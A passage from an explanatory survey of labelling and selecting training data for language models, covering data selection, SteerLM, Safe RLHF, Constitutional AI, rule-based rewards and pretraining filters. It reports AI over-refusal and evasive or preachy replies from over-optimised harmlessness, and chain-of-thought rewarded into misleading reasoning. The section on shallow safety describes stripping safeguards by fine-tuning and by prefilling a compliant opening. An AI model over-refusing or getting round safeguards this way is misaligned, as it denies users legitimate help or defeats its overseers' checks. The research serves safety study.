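Llama 2 7B scored 2.6 to 3.7 points higher on three tests when trained on the selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples than when trained on a random 5%. Training on the full pool gave better results than the selected 5% on two of the three tests. Mistral 7B scored higher on all three with the selected 5% than with the full pool. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, but a developer can reuse them for other tasks.

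Comparing gradients can identify relevant examples that don't look like the target. In one case, the target was a Bengali question with a passage containing the answer. Two simpler methods, which compared word frequencies and the model's internal representations, picked Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, including hate speech detection. LESS, which compares gradients, picked an English example that also involved answering a question from a passage.

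### Attributes that users can set later

SteerLM, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2023, can use labels without discarding any data. As *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describes it, people first score a set of answers for attributes such as quality, humour and helpfulness. A prediction model learns from these scores and then labels much larger datasets. The language model trains on demonstrations whose prompts include the scores. This is a form of conditional training that uses several graded scores instead of a single good or bad tag. Poor answers can therefore stay in the data, and the user or developer can later choose the scores they want. In an optional last step, the model generates new answers and trains on those too.

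NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets supply human scores for training. In the 2023 dataset, people rated answers from 0 to 4 on attributes such as correctness, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer* (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on these labels and OpenAssistant's to predict nine attributes. It then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the labelled answers.

Putting a score in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the answer will match it. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original training never enforces this, and proposes SteerLM 2.0 to correct it. The target comes from Bayes' rule:

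$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y) \, P(y \mid x)$$

Here $a$ stands for the requested attribute scores. An answer $y$ should be likely if it is a plausible reply to the prompt $x$ and the prediction model would give it those scores. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training moves the answers' probabilities towards this target. In a separate test, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* found that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and had very high perplexity, meaning that the model used to measure perplexity gave its text low probability.

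HelpSteer3 (2025) puts more emphasis on written feedback and preferences between two answers. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses the original format for one of its comparison models, which it trains on 361,018 conversations with a list of attributes and levels at the start of the prompt.

### Cutting 10,000 examples to 1,000

Suppose a developer has 10,000 tagged examples and can train on 1,000 of them to improve a model's answers to medical questions. The numbers below are invented for illustration, on the assumption that good answers are equally common in every category. The gradient column is only a plausible guess.

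| Type of example | Pool | Tags | LLM judge | Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 800 | 800 | 80 | 450 | 80 |
| Other medical tasks, such as translating leaflets | 400 | 200 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Questions about finding causes in other fields | 1,800 | 0 | 180 | 400 | 180 |
| Everything else | 7,000 | 0 | 700 | 100 | 700 |

Selecting by tags keeps all 800 medical questions, including any with dangerous answers, and fills the remaining places with other medical tasks. An AlpaGasus-style judge keeps highly rated answers, but they cover the same mix of topics as a random sample. DEITA would probably select a similar mix with fewer repeats, perhaps keeping two of thirty questions about normal blood pressure.

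The gradient method needs a few target examples, such as patients' descriptions of symptoms with careful answers about likely causes. It might then keep an example about why a car won't start, because that also requires working back from symptoms to a cause. SteerLM doesn't select examples. The developer could add attribute scores to all 10,000 examples, or to the 1,000 chosen by another method, then ask the trained model for high correctness, with low complexity for patients and higher complexity for doctors.

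Combining the labels would be sensible. The tags reduce the pool to 1,200 medical examples, and a judge can then remove the 200 with the worst answers.

### Is selection better than a random sample?

Early results suggested that selection was very effective, but they came from separate experiments with different datasets, tests and amounts of training data. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) compared four methods under the same conditions: AlpaGasus, DEITA, choosing the longest answers, and Cherry, which favours examples where the instruction does little to make the answer easier to predict. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples from each of four datasets, which ranged in size from 15,000 to 196,000 examples. The main baseline was the average result from three random samples.

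On AlpacaEval, only DEITA consistently beat random selection. Cherry was the best method with 5,000 examples from Dolly, a dataset written by employees of the software company Databricks, but the worst with 10,000. Results on AlpacaEval and IFEval had little relation, so the best method depended on the test. Selection could also cost more than it saved. Running DEITA on Alpaca cost about $34 in rented computing, while training on all of Alpaca cost about $16.

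The scores did contain some useful information. Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples that excluded every example any of the methods had chosen, and models trained on these samples usually did worst. An ordinary random sample does better partly because it includes some of the good examples.

These experiments date from 2024 and tested general instruction following, where a method has no particular target. Diddee and Ippolito themselves expected selection to be more reliable with a known target. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested that case on a much larger scale. They built a pool of 5.8 million examples from the sources of Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3, and a smaller pool of 200,000. For each of seven tasks, they selected 10,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. The table shows some of the average scores:

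| Method | Uses target examples | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | No | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Medium perplexity | No | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD (the score behind Cherry) | No | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | Yes | 44.2 | Not run |
| GTR embeddings | Yes | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| RDS+ | Yes | 46.4 | 50.5 |

RDS+ averages the internal representations that the base model produces for an example, giving later tokens more weight, and compares this average with that of each target example. It then takes the closest match to each target example in turn until it has enough. LESS needs much more compute, too much for the team to run it on the larger pool. The second similarity method in the table uses GTR, a separate model that turns text into lists of numbers for comparison. Another such model, NV-Embed, did slightly worse with the larger pool, so having target examples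 wasn't enough alone.

RDS+ improved some tasks much more than others. With the larger pool, it scored 33.9 on GSM8K's maths problems, about double the 16.5 of balanced random selection, but it led by only 2.2 points on the MMLU knowledge test. When the team selected a single dataset of 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, for all seven tasks, RDS+ averaged 50.9, level with training on the whole pool, while balanced random selection averaged 47.5. RDS+ needs extra computing to select the data, and its gains justified this only for datasets of roughly this size or larger.

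In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of measuring how close examples are to the target task, and several ways of using those measurements to select between 500 and 10,000 examples. Targeted selection usually beat random selection when few examples were selected, but random selection often caught up as the number grew. When they selected from a different pool, Dolci Instruct, the differences between methods were inconsistent. In some cases, fine-tuning on examples chosen by even the strongest methods didn't improve the model.

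Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. In the medical example, choosing 1,000 examples by tag gives ten times as many medical questions as a random sample. Choosing 5,000 gives only twice as many, because a random half of the pool already contains about 400 of the 800. Nayak and colleagues derive a more general limit, which in simplified form is

$$L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{selected}} \leq C \left[ \varepsilon(B) + W(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{Q}) + W(\mathcal{S}^*, \mathcal{Q}) \right]$$

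The left side is the extra test loss from training on a random sample instead of $\mathcal{S}^*$, the subset of the same size closest to the target examples $\mathcal{Q}$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the pool, $W$ measures the distance between two collections, $C$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(B)$ shrinks as the number of selected examples $B$ grows. If the pool already resembles the target, $W(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{Q})$ is small and there is less to gain from selection. The proof assumes a much simpler loss than a language model's, so the formula is more useful for explaining this gain than for predicting it.

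Selection methods can also optimise a measure that doesn't match test performance. Nayak and colleagues sorted the pool into ten bands by distance from the target examples and trained on 500 examples from each. Distance reliably predicted the loss on the target examples only when it was measured with LESS's gradients. Yet in the closest band, selecting with a general embedding model led to better test scores than selecting with LESS on four of five tasks, despite a higher loss. Random sampling doesn't rely on a single measure of usefulness, and it tends to preserve the pool's variety.

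When a developer has a narrow target, a large mixed pool of data and a small training budget, the evidence supports selecting data using examples from the target task or domain. The evidence for selecting by general quality scores is weaker. Any selection method needs to be compared with a random sample of the same size, which is inexpensive to do.

### What narrowing costs in other skills

Filtering training data for accuracy can still remove useful examples. The AlpaGasus model with 7 billion parameters scored 38.8 on MMLU, compared with 40.9 for the model trained on all of Alpaca, and the 13-billion-parameter version also scored nearly two points lower. The model that Lu and colleagues trained on 6,000 examples did well at extracting information but fell behind other models at role-play and reasoning.

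Ivison and colleagues found a much larger loss in skills that the target examples didn't cover, even though they selected 939,000 examples from the sources of Tülu 3 to train Llama 3.1 8B. For one version, the target examples came from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult user requests. Compared with balanced random selection, this raised the AlpacaEval chat score from 72.4 to 84.5. But the score on TyDiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, fell from 68.8 to 49.4, and the score on SQuAD, which tests finding answers in a passage, fell from 87.4 to 66.3.

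The same target examples did far less damage when used to select from the Tülu 2 pool. The average across the seven tests was 50.4, about three points above balanced random selection, although the SQuAD score still fell from 87.9 to 81.3. The damage is therefore hard to predict from the target examples alone.

A broader set of target examples can prevent much of this loss. When Ivison and colleagues selected data from the Tülu 3 pool using examples from all seven tasks, the average score rose to 76.1, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection, though the coding score fell by 3.4 points. The developer of the medical assistant could also include target examples for arithmetic, ordinary conversation and other languages. Refusals would need their own target examples and a separate test, because none of the seven tasks measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

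## How do labels reduce harmful answers during fine-tuning?

A model fine-tuned only on helpfulness labels also becomes more willing to help with harmful requests. A detailed plan for robbing a bank is more useful to the person who asked for it than a vague one, so an annotator who judges only helpfulness should prefer the detailed plan. Developers also need harm labels to teach the model when not to help.

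### The conflict between helpful and harmless

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmfulness labels separately. Crowd workers chatted with a model and saw two replies at each turn. For one dataset, they asked for ordinary help and chose the better reply. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and chose the more harmful reply. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

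Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other. This means the two sets of labels often favour opposite answers, since unrelated labels would give an accuracy of about 50%. Training on both datasets together mostly solved this problem for the reward models, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture.

The problem then returned in another form during reinforcement learning. Early versions of the assistant overreacted in the same way to any remotely sensitive message, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think they had over-optimised for harmlessness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on every red-teaming prompt, and is much easier to learn than being helpful.

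The way the researchers collected the labels made this worse. In red-teaming conversations, workers chose the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from it, so the conversations became steadily more harmful. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few skilled responses, such as explaining why a request is dangerous and trying to talk the user out of it. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem. The researchers recommended that others have workers choose the better reply instead.

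### Separate labels in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

In two later datasets, *BeaverTails* (2023) and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), annotators judge each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to pick a lock, annotators might prefer full instructions for helpfulness and a refusal for harmlessness. With a single preference label, the annotator has to decide how to balance the two, and nobody can recover the separate judgements from the label.

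Separate labels allow a developer to train two models. One is an ordinary reward model $R$ for helpfulness. The other is a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced this approach in *Safe RLHF* (2023), with a loss for the cost model that can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[ \log \sigma( C_1 - C_2 ) + \log \sigma( s_1 C_1 ) + \log \sigma( s_2 C_2 ) \big]$$

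Here $C_1$ is the cost of the answer that the annotator judged more harmful and $C_2$ is the cost of the other. The labels $s_1$ and $s_2$ are $+1$ for an answer marked harmful and $-1$ for one marked safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry comparison. The other terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below it. Two harmful answers can therefore both have a positive cost, even though the annotator judged one less harmful than the other.

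The language model then trains towards the highest average reward it can get with an average cost at or below a limit. In practice, it maximises $R - \lambda C$, where $R$ is the reward and $C$ is the cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks once it falls below, weakening the pressure towards further caution. But the limit applies to an average, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others.

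*PKU-SafeRLHF* reports that models trained with the two separate preferences were significantly safer than models trained with a single combined preference. The training method also differed, since the single-preference models used ordinary reinforcement learning without a cost model. The comparison therefore supports the whole approach but can't isolate the benefit of the extra labels.

Developers can also reuse separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels to train models that balance the two differently. For example, the developers of a children's tutor and of a tool for security researchers could use the same annotations but weight them differently. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) relabelled 10,000 BeaverTails examples with the dataset's published reward and cost models to examine the trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness.

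### Constitutional AI

Labelling harm takes people time and can expose them to upsetting material. It is also hard to tell what standard tens of thousands of labels together represent. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a two-stage training method that replaced the human harm labels with a model's judgements, based on a set of short written principles they called a constitution.

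In the first stage, a model writes new demonstrations:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a red-teaming prompt. In the paper's example, a user asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The researchers draw one of 16 principles at random and ask the model to criticise its own answer. The model points out that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
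3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the harm, and now advises against the hack.
4. The process repeats with newly drawn principles, for four rounds of criticism and revision in total.
5. A fresh pretrained model trains on the revised answers from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful answers that preserve its usefulness.

The researchers used 182,831 red-teaming prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them and a model wrote the rest. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, revising without criticism worked nearly as well. Each further revision raised the harmlessness score from a reward model but lowered the helpfulness score.

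The second stage produces preference labels. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each red-teaming prompt. A separate feedback model sees both answers and a randomly drawn principle, and chooses between options A and B. One principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The label is the feedback model's probability $p$ for option A, rescaled so that the two options add up to one. A reward model can learn from such a soft label with the loss

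$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

This loss is smallest when the gap between the rewards equals $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 0.4, and a label of 0.99 to a gap of about 4.6. Bai and colleagues got much better results from these soft labels than from labels of 0 and 1. When they had the feedback model reason in writing before it chose, its probabilities became extreme because the reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, and the trained assistant gave more extreme responses. Restricting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

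The final reward model was trained on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as usual. The method uses no human labels for harm, but people still wrote the principles, the worked examples and many of the prompts.

Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. However, the researchers had asked these workers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The human labels were collected earlier, without this instruction, and probably rewarded evasiveness. Some of the new assistant's advantage may therefore come from a better definition of harmlessness and not from using an AI annotator.

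Too much training on the AI labels also led to harsh replies and stock phrases, such as assurances that users were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, which seemed to help. The same correction with human labels would have required collecting new comparisons.

### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves a lot to the judge's interpretation. OpenAI tried a more detailed approach, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They had found that human annotators filled gaps in the guidelines with their own assumptions. For requests about self-harm, for example, some favoured answers that gave a US hotline number, which wouldn't help users elsewhere.

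The researchers first wrote down what kind of response each type of request should get. Some requests call for a brief refusal, some for a more sympathetic one, and others for an ordinary answer. They then broke the desired behaviour into propositions that are either true or false, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer is judgemental towards the user". An LLM judge estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer, and a formula combines the estimates:

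$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_{i} w_i \, \phi_i$$

Here $r_{\text{helpful}}$ is the score from a helpfulness reward model, $\phi_i$ is the judge's probability for proposition $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. The table gives an example with invented numbers for a request for bomb-making instructions. The weights are 2 for refusing, −1.5 for being judgemental and −4 for disallowed content.

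| Answer | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgemental | Disallowed content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Instructions | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.8 |

The helpfulness model alone would have put the instructions first. To find suitable weights, the researchers used model-written answers whose correct order follows from the policy, and minimised a hinge loss:

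$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[ \max(0, \; 1 - r_{\text{total}}(y_{\text{better}}) + r_{\text{total}}(y_{\text{worse}})) \big]$$

The loss is zero once every better answer scores at least one point higher than every worse one, as in the table. There are only a few weights, so fitting them is quick. If the policy changes, the developer can edit a proposition or the ranking and refit the weights.

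Mu and colleagues combined the rates of avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding unnecessary refusals into an F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so it is high only if both are high. Their method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. Refusals suit this approach because a good one is short and easy to describe. Listing the propositions that make an answer about a medical risk sensible would be much harder.

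### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards both start from a written policy, but neither requires the finished model to learn its text. OpenAI instead taught the text of its policies to its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) explains the method.

In one method, researchers begin with a reasoning model that has had no safety training and with prompts labelled by category, such as self-harm or illicit behaviour. For each prompt, the model receives the relevant part of the safety policy and reasons about how it applies before answering. A judge model that is also given the policy scores the results. The researchers discard the poor ones, delete the policy from the remaining prompts, and fine-tune the model on these examples. To reproduce the reasoning without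 the policy in the prompt, the model has to learn the policy's content.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the judge again uses the policy to score answers. The researchers hide the chain of reasoning from the judge here, because rewarding it directly could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good but is misleading.

The policy shapes the demonstrations, the filter and the reward, and no human labels the safety of individual answers. Guan and colleagues report that the method made models harder to trick into harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests, whereas earlier methods had often improved one at the expense of the other. But a gap or ambiguity in the policy can affect every stage. If the judge makes the same error as the model in applying a clause, the filter will keep the mistaken answer and reinforcement learning will reward it.

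### Few demonstrations, and the start of over-refusal

Companies use these methods on a large scale, but training a model to imitate a small number of safe responses can also make it much safer. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations, each pairing an unsafe request with a safe response, to 20,000 general demonstrations from the Alpaca dataset. A few hundred safety demonstrations, about 3% of the data, made LLaMA's answers substantially safer and had little effect on its results in standard tests of capability and helpfulness.

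Bianchi and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on more safety demonstrations were more likely to over-refuse, meaning they refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They saw this on prompts in the style of XSTest, a test that includes safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

The training data would explain this pattern. If every training prompt that mentions killing gets a refusal, the model can predict the right response from that word alone, and the data doesn't teach it a finer distinction. The obvious remedy is to include contrasting examples, such as helpful answers about killing a process, getting rid of weeds or cleaning up mercury. The 3% figure comes from a small 2023 model and one mixture of data, so it doesn't give a safe amount for other models. A developer would have to increase the number of safety examples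 gradually and test for harmful answers and over-refusal each time.

### Harm categories, routes and words

A single label for harm also hides which kinds of harm the training data covers. In *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, Liu found that harm categories were very unevenly represented in Anthropic's published red-teaming data. He argues for a separate label for each type of harm, partly because different regions tolerate different content. A harm taxonomy is a list of harm types with definitions, and three recent projects use harm taxonomies in different ways.

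In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to check requests and answers. Their training data already had safe or unsafe labels. They asked GPT-4.1 to assign each unsafe item one of 14 harm categories, such as violence, privacy violation or misinformation, and automatically labelled safe items "benign". They used the same scheme for 11 types of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

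This conditional labelling saves money because GPT-4.1 only reads the items labelled unsafe, but any mistake in the first label carries over to the second. A dangerous answer wrongly labelled safe becomes "benign" without another check, and GPT-4.1 has to assign a harm category to a harmless request wrongly labelled unsafe. The advice to vacuum up mercury could easily be labelled safe at the first step. If somebody marked it unsafe, it would probably fall under misinformation, which includes false health claims.

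GLiGuard, a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters, scored nearly as well as classifiers at least 23 times larger. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 87.7 on tests of harmful requests, compared with 89.4 for the best of the larger classifiers. Flagging a request whenever the category label indicated harm, even if the safe-or-unsafe label didn't, raised the score on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, from 95.8 to 99.0. But it lowered the score on OpenAI's moderation test from 73.0 to 69.0.

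The classifier's false alarms included "Like a gun?" and a question about the least enjoyable part of family gatherings. On answers from XSTest, it scored below five of the six larger classifiers. If a developer used such a classifier to label fine-tuning data, its false alarms could teach the fine-tuned model to refuse harmless requests. Some apparent errors came from doubtful test labels, such as a "safe" label on "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?"

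Harm categories can also determine how a system corrects an answer. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) added six correctors to a model without changing the model itself. Five deal with profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour and violence, and the sixth handles general harm. A router predicts the type of harm in the model's answer and activates the matching corrector, which rewrites the answer.

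Each training example for this system needs a prompt, a harmful answer, a corrected answer and a harm type. Campbell and colleagues took the first three from existing datasets. In BeaverTails, they paired every unsafe answer with every safe answer to the same prompt. From the Safe RLHF data, they kept only prompts with one safe and one unsafe answer. They used another model, Granite Guardian, to assign the harm types.

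The router's F1 score was above 80% on all three test datasets. Since Granite Guardian also labelled the test data, this score measures agreement with Granite Guardian, not with people. LLM judges rated the specialised correctors about as highly for rewriting harmful answers as the ordinary Granite models they were built on. The system also handles only one type of harm per answer, although an answer can contain more than one, such as a violent threat that is also racist.

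Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, labelled individual words in FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with answers. A language model first labels each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, a simple rule then marks nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and leaves out words such as "of" and "the". The researchers had tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, and comparing the word probabilities of a censored and an uncensored model, but neither method gave reasonable labels.

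In harmful answers to harmful prompts, this process marked 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words. These labels are rough. In "vacuum up the beads", the rule would mark "vacuum" and "beads", but both words also appear in the official warning against doing so, so only the sentence label distinguishes the harmful advice from the warning.

A monitor can be trained on word labels to stop an answer partway through. One such monitor counts harmful tokens and ends the answer when the count reaches a set number. It matched classifiers that read the whole answer, with F1 scores above 95%, after seeing 18% of the tokens on average.

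Li and colleagues also used the monitor's scores in DPO. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer as a whole. Their version replaces the rejected answer's term with

$$\gamma \sum_{t} s_t \log \rho_t$$

where $s_t$ is the harm score of token $t$, $\rho_t$ is the single-token version of the earlier ratio $\rho_l$, and $\gamma$ plays the role of $\beta$. Tokens with a score near zero hardly count, so training concentrates on the harmful parts. GPT-4.1 gave the resulting model higher harmlessness scores than one trained with ordinary DPO, while average helpfulness slipped from 5.61 to 5.42 out of 10. The researchers call this experiment preliminary.

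### Is safety training shallow?

All these methods change how a model responds, but they may leave its harmful knowledge in place, and further fine-tuning can easily bring the old behaviour back. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety behaviour by fine-tuning it on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless datasets such as Alpaca also weakened its safety behaviour, though less severely. A company could therefore make its medical assistant less safe by training it on medical questions.

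*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) suggests that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens in an answer. A refusal usually starts with words such as "I can't", and even a model without safety training tends to continue with a refusal after those words. Training can therefore reduce its loss a great deal by changing only the opening. If an attacker supplies a compliant opening, or later fine-tuning makes one more likely, the model may go on to comply.

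Different labels can correct part of this. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so that it learned to stop after a bad start. This made several attacks less effective. They also proposed a fine-tuning loss that limits changes to the first few tokens, which helped preserve safety during later training. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose such a loss, but someone who has downloaded the model's weights can leave it out.

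Another option is to mix safety demonstrations into the later fine-tuning data. Results from Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a few hundred demonstrations might be enough for an ordinary dataset, but they offer little protection against a user who wants a harmful model. External classifiers and monitors don't depend on the model's training, so fine-tuning leaves them intact, though whoever runs the model can switch a monitor off. They can also catch an answer that starts well and goes wrong. In one example from Li and colleagues, the answer starts with a statement that poaching is illegal and damaging, then gives a step-by-step guide.

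The objection is strongest for models with public weights, where an attacker controls all later training. Removing harmful text before pretraining might protect these models for longer, because it aims to keep them from learning the harmful knowledge at all. Shallow training is still useful for a model that stays on a company's servers, because most users never fine-tune the model and many harmful requests are not sophisticated attacks. But the company needs to repeat its tests for harmful answers and over-refusal after every round of fine-tuning, even when the data looks harmless.

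## How is a pretraining corpus labelled?

A developer who wants to remove harmful text before pretraining, or to pick out the most useful text, has to label the corpus first. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, and running a large language model over all of them would usually cost too much. Developers therefore train a classifier on a labelled sample, usually in five steps:

1. Write a rubric that defines the label.
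2. Have people or a strong language model apply the rubric to a sample of pages.
3. Train a small classifier to predict those labels.
4. Run the classifier over the whole corpus.
5. Set a threshold that decides which pages to keep.

### A rubric for educational value

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built a corpus of 15 trillion tokens called FineWeb from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many of their first filters were simple rules. To choose rules, they compared more than 50 statistics, such as the share of lines that end in punctuation, between a better and a worse version of the same crawl. The three rules they added this way removed about 22% of the tokens and raised average test results by about 1%. Such rules catch badly formatted pages and lists of keywords, but they can't be used to separate good explanations from poor ones.

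For that, the team wrote a rubric for educational value. A page collects points as it meets each criterion:

| Points | What the page offers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, perhaps among advertisements |
| 2 | Potentially useful material, but superficial or disorganised |
| 3 | A coherent introduction to concepts from the school curriculum |
| 4 | Something like a textbook chapter, with little irrelevant material |
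| 5 | Outstanding material for teaching schoolchildren |

Llama-3-70B-Instruct applied the rubric to 460,000 random pages and briefly justified each score. The team referred to schoolchildren in the rubric to stop the model favouring highly technical pages, such as scientific abstracts.

The classifier has two parts. An existing model with 110 million parameters turns a page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression turns the list into a score:

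$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of numbers for page $x$. Training on 410,000 of Llama's scores adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A page stays in the corpus if its score rounds to 3 or more. On the other 50,000 pages, the classifier's decisions matched Llama's with an F1 score of 82%. This measures agreement with Llama, not whether Llama's scores were right.

Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 GPUs. Llama has over 600 times as many parameters as the small model, so scoring every page with it could have taken millions of hours. The pages that passed, about 1.3 trillion tokens, became FineWeb-Edu.

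Penedo and colleagues then trained one model on FineWeb and another on FineWeb-Edu, each with 1.7 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. The filter raised the score on the MMLU knowledge test from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Both tests resemble the material that scores highly on the rubric. The filter also raised the share of pages on education and history and lowered the share on business, entertainment and travel. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting scientific papers and program code, but worse at predicting Reddit posts and most general web text.

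The classifier also responds to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across this classifier and two similar ones, between 5% and 7% of pages went from failing to passing. The rewriting model may have changed some of the content too, so these figures are approximate.

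Part of the problem seems to come from the language model's labels. When students applied the same rubric to 100 of the pages, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could well be smaller.

### Examples of good text instead of a rubric

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained a quality classifier to distinguish 200,000 texts that they took to be good from 200,000 random web pages, so they didn't need to score any pages for the training data. Half of the good texts came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. The rest came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team paired each question with its highest-scoring answer, so Reddit users' votes served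 as human labels.

The classifier uses fastText, a simple and very fast method based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Its score is the estimated probability that a page belongs to the good group. The project, called DCLM, keeps the 10% of pages with the highest scores. Some of the random pages labelled "bad" must be good, so that label is often wrong, and the score is best read as measuring resemblance to the chosen examples. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that those examples are mostly instructions and questions with answers rather than encyclopaedia articles or books.

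The choice of examples made a large difference. The table gives results for models with 7 billion parameters. The score is an average over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Examples of good text | Share of pages kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 20% | 38.7 |
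| Wikipedia, books and popular web links | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia alone | 10% | 35.7 |

The team also tried prompting a language model to classify each page as suitable or unsuitable for pretraining. In a test with smaller models, this filter scored 28.6, compared with 30.2 for fastText and 27.5 with neither. They found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying useful training text. People may be judging whether a page is pleasant or well written rather than how much a model learns from it.

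In a comparison by Li, Fang and colleagues, a model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM's data scored 50.8% on MMLU, and one trained on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. The two projects also used different methods to extract text from web pages and remove duplicates, so the classifiers may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that a carefully written rubric and a 70-billion-parameter annotator don't guarantee a better filter than well-chosen examples and word counts.

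### Pages that discuss a harm and pages that commit it

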